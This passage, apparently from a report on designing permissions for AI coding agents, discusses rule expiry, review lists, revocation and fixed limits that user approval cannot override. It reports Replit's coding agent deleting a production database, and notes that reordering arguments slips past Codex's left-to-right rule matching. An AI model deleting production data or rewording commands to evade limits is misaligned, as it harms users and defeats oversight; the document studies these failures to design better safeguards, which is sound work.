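A user may scope a rule well and still keep it too long. An expiry date helps because the permission ends if the user does nothing. If someone needs a rule for a week but it lasts a year, it is unnecessary for 51 of 52 weeks. With a 30-day limit, it would be unnecessary for just over three weeks.

Tests so far have examined whether expiry can work technically, but not how people respond to it. Santos-Grueiro's experiment with coding agents had good results, but it didn't include people deciding how long a permission should last.

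Expiry also creates new prompts. A person with 20 rules that expired every month would have to renew up to 20 a month, and might approve the renewals as automatically as other prompts. Letting only unused rules expire would be less work, and would resemble Google Cloud's recommendation to remove unused permissions. But it would not remove a bad rule that the agent uses every day.

A periodic review could catch some badly drawn scopes. It would list each active rule with its date, the reason for it, what the agent had done under it, and a button to narrow or delete it. Unlike an approval prompt, the list could wait until the user had time to read it.

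Software practitioners say they want much of this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.9% of them wanted persistent information or logs of what an agent had done, 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what it had accessed. One interviewee asked for a permanent place to see which permissions were active.

People who want a list may not use it. Users of the phone privacy assistant rarely changed the settings they had accepted, despite daily reminders. Those settings restricted access, so the comparison is loose, but relying on voluntary review to remove broad permissions would still be risky.

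Revoking a permission needs to take effect everywhere, but when a user deletes a rule, an overlapping rule may still allow the same action. The screen should therefore show what the agent will still be able to do after the deletion.

### Limits that no confirmation can exceed

All the designs so far depend on the user noticing something or on a rule ending in time. A fixed upper limit works even if the user accepts a bad rule. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual order, in which the system first blocks anything on a list of prohibitions, then runs anything the user has allowed, and asks a person about the rest. It recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether someone could undo them.

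Wang and colleagues trace the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a configuration that let the agent write to production systems during a development task. A fixed rule against writing to production from a development project would have prevented the deletion, whatever else the user had approved.

OpenAI's *Rules* says that administrators can enforce restrictive rules for their organization in Codex, so a user could accept a broad rule for `git` without overriding an administrator's prohibition.

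ConLeash lets users write their own fixed limits, and Li and colleagues tested this with the same 16 participants. In three tasks with a live agent, participants typed restrictions to protect a tax document, to protect private notes, or to stop the agent from completing a purchase. ConLeash correctly translated and enforced 45 of the 48 restrictions. The three failures came from two people whose wording was too vague, such as "don't touch my photos".

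This is good evidence that people can state a limit in ordinary language when they know what to protect. But the task descriptions specified what to protect, so the experiment can't show whether people would have thought of it themselves. Product designers could supply sensible limits for common dangers, and users could add limits for dangers that only they know about.

Good limits also make broad rules safer, which reduces the need for prompts. In the earlier example, with $2,000 of harm per unwanted action, a rule for all of `git` cost $200 and a rule for `git push` cost $65. If fixed limits blocked nine in ten of the unwanted actions, the cost of the `git` rule would fall to $20. The user would then see fewer prompts and face less risk than with the `git push` rule and no limits.

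A limit has to describe the danger accurately to work. In Codex, a rule against `git push --force` would stop `git push --force origin main`, but not `git push origin main --force`, because Codex compares words in order from the left. Enforcing such a limit where the action takes effect is more reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* gives the example of GitHub's coding agent, which can upload its work to a separate branch but can't push directly to the project's default branch. The wording of the command then makes no difference, though someone has to merge the agent's changes separately to get them onto the default branch.
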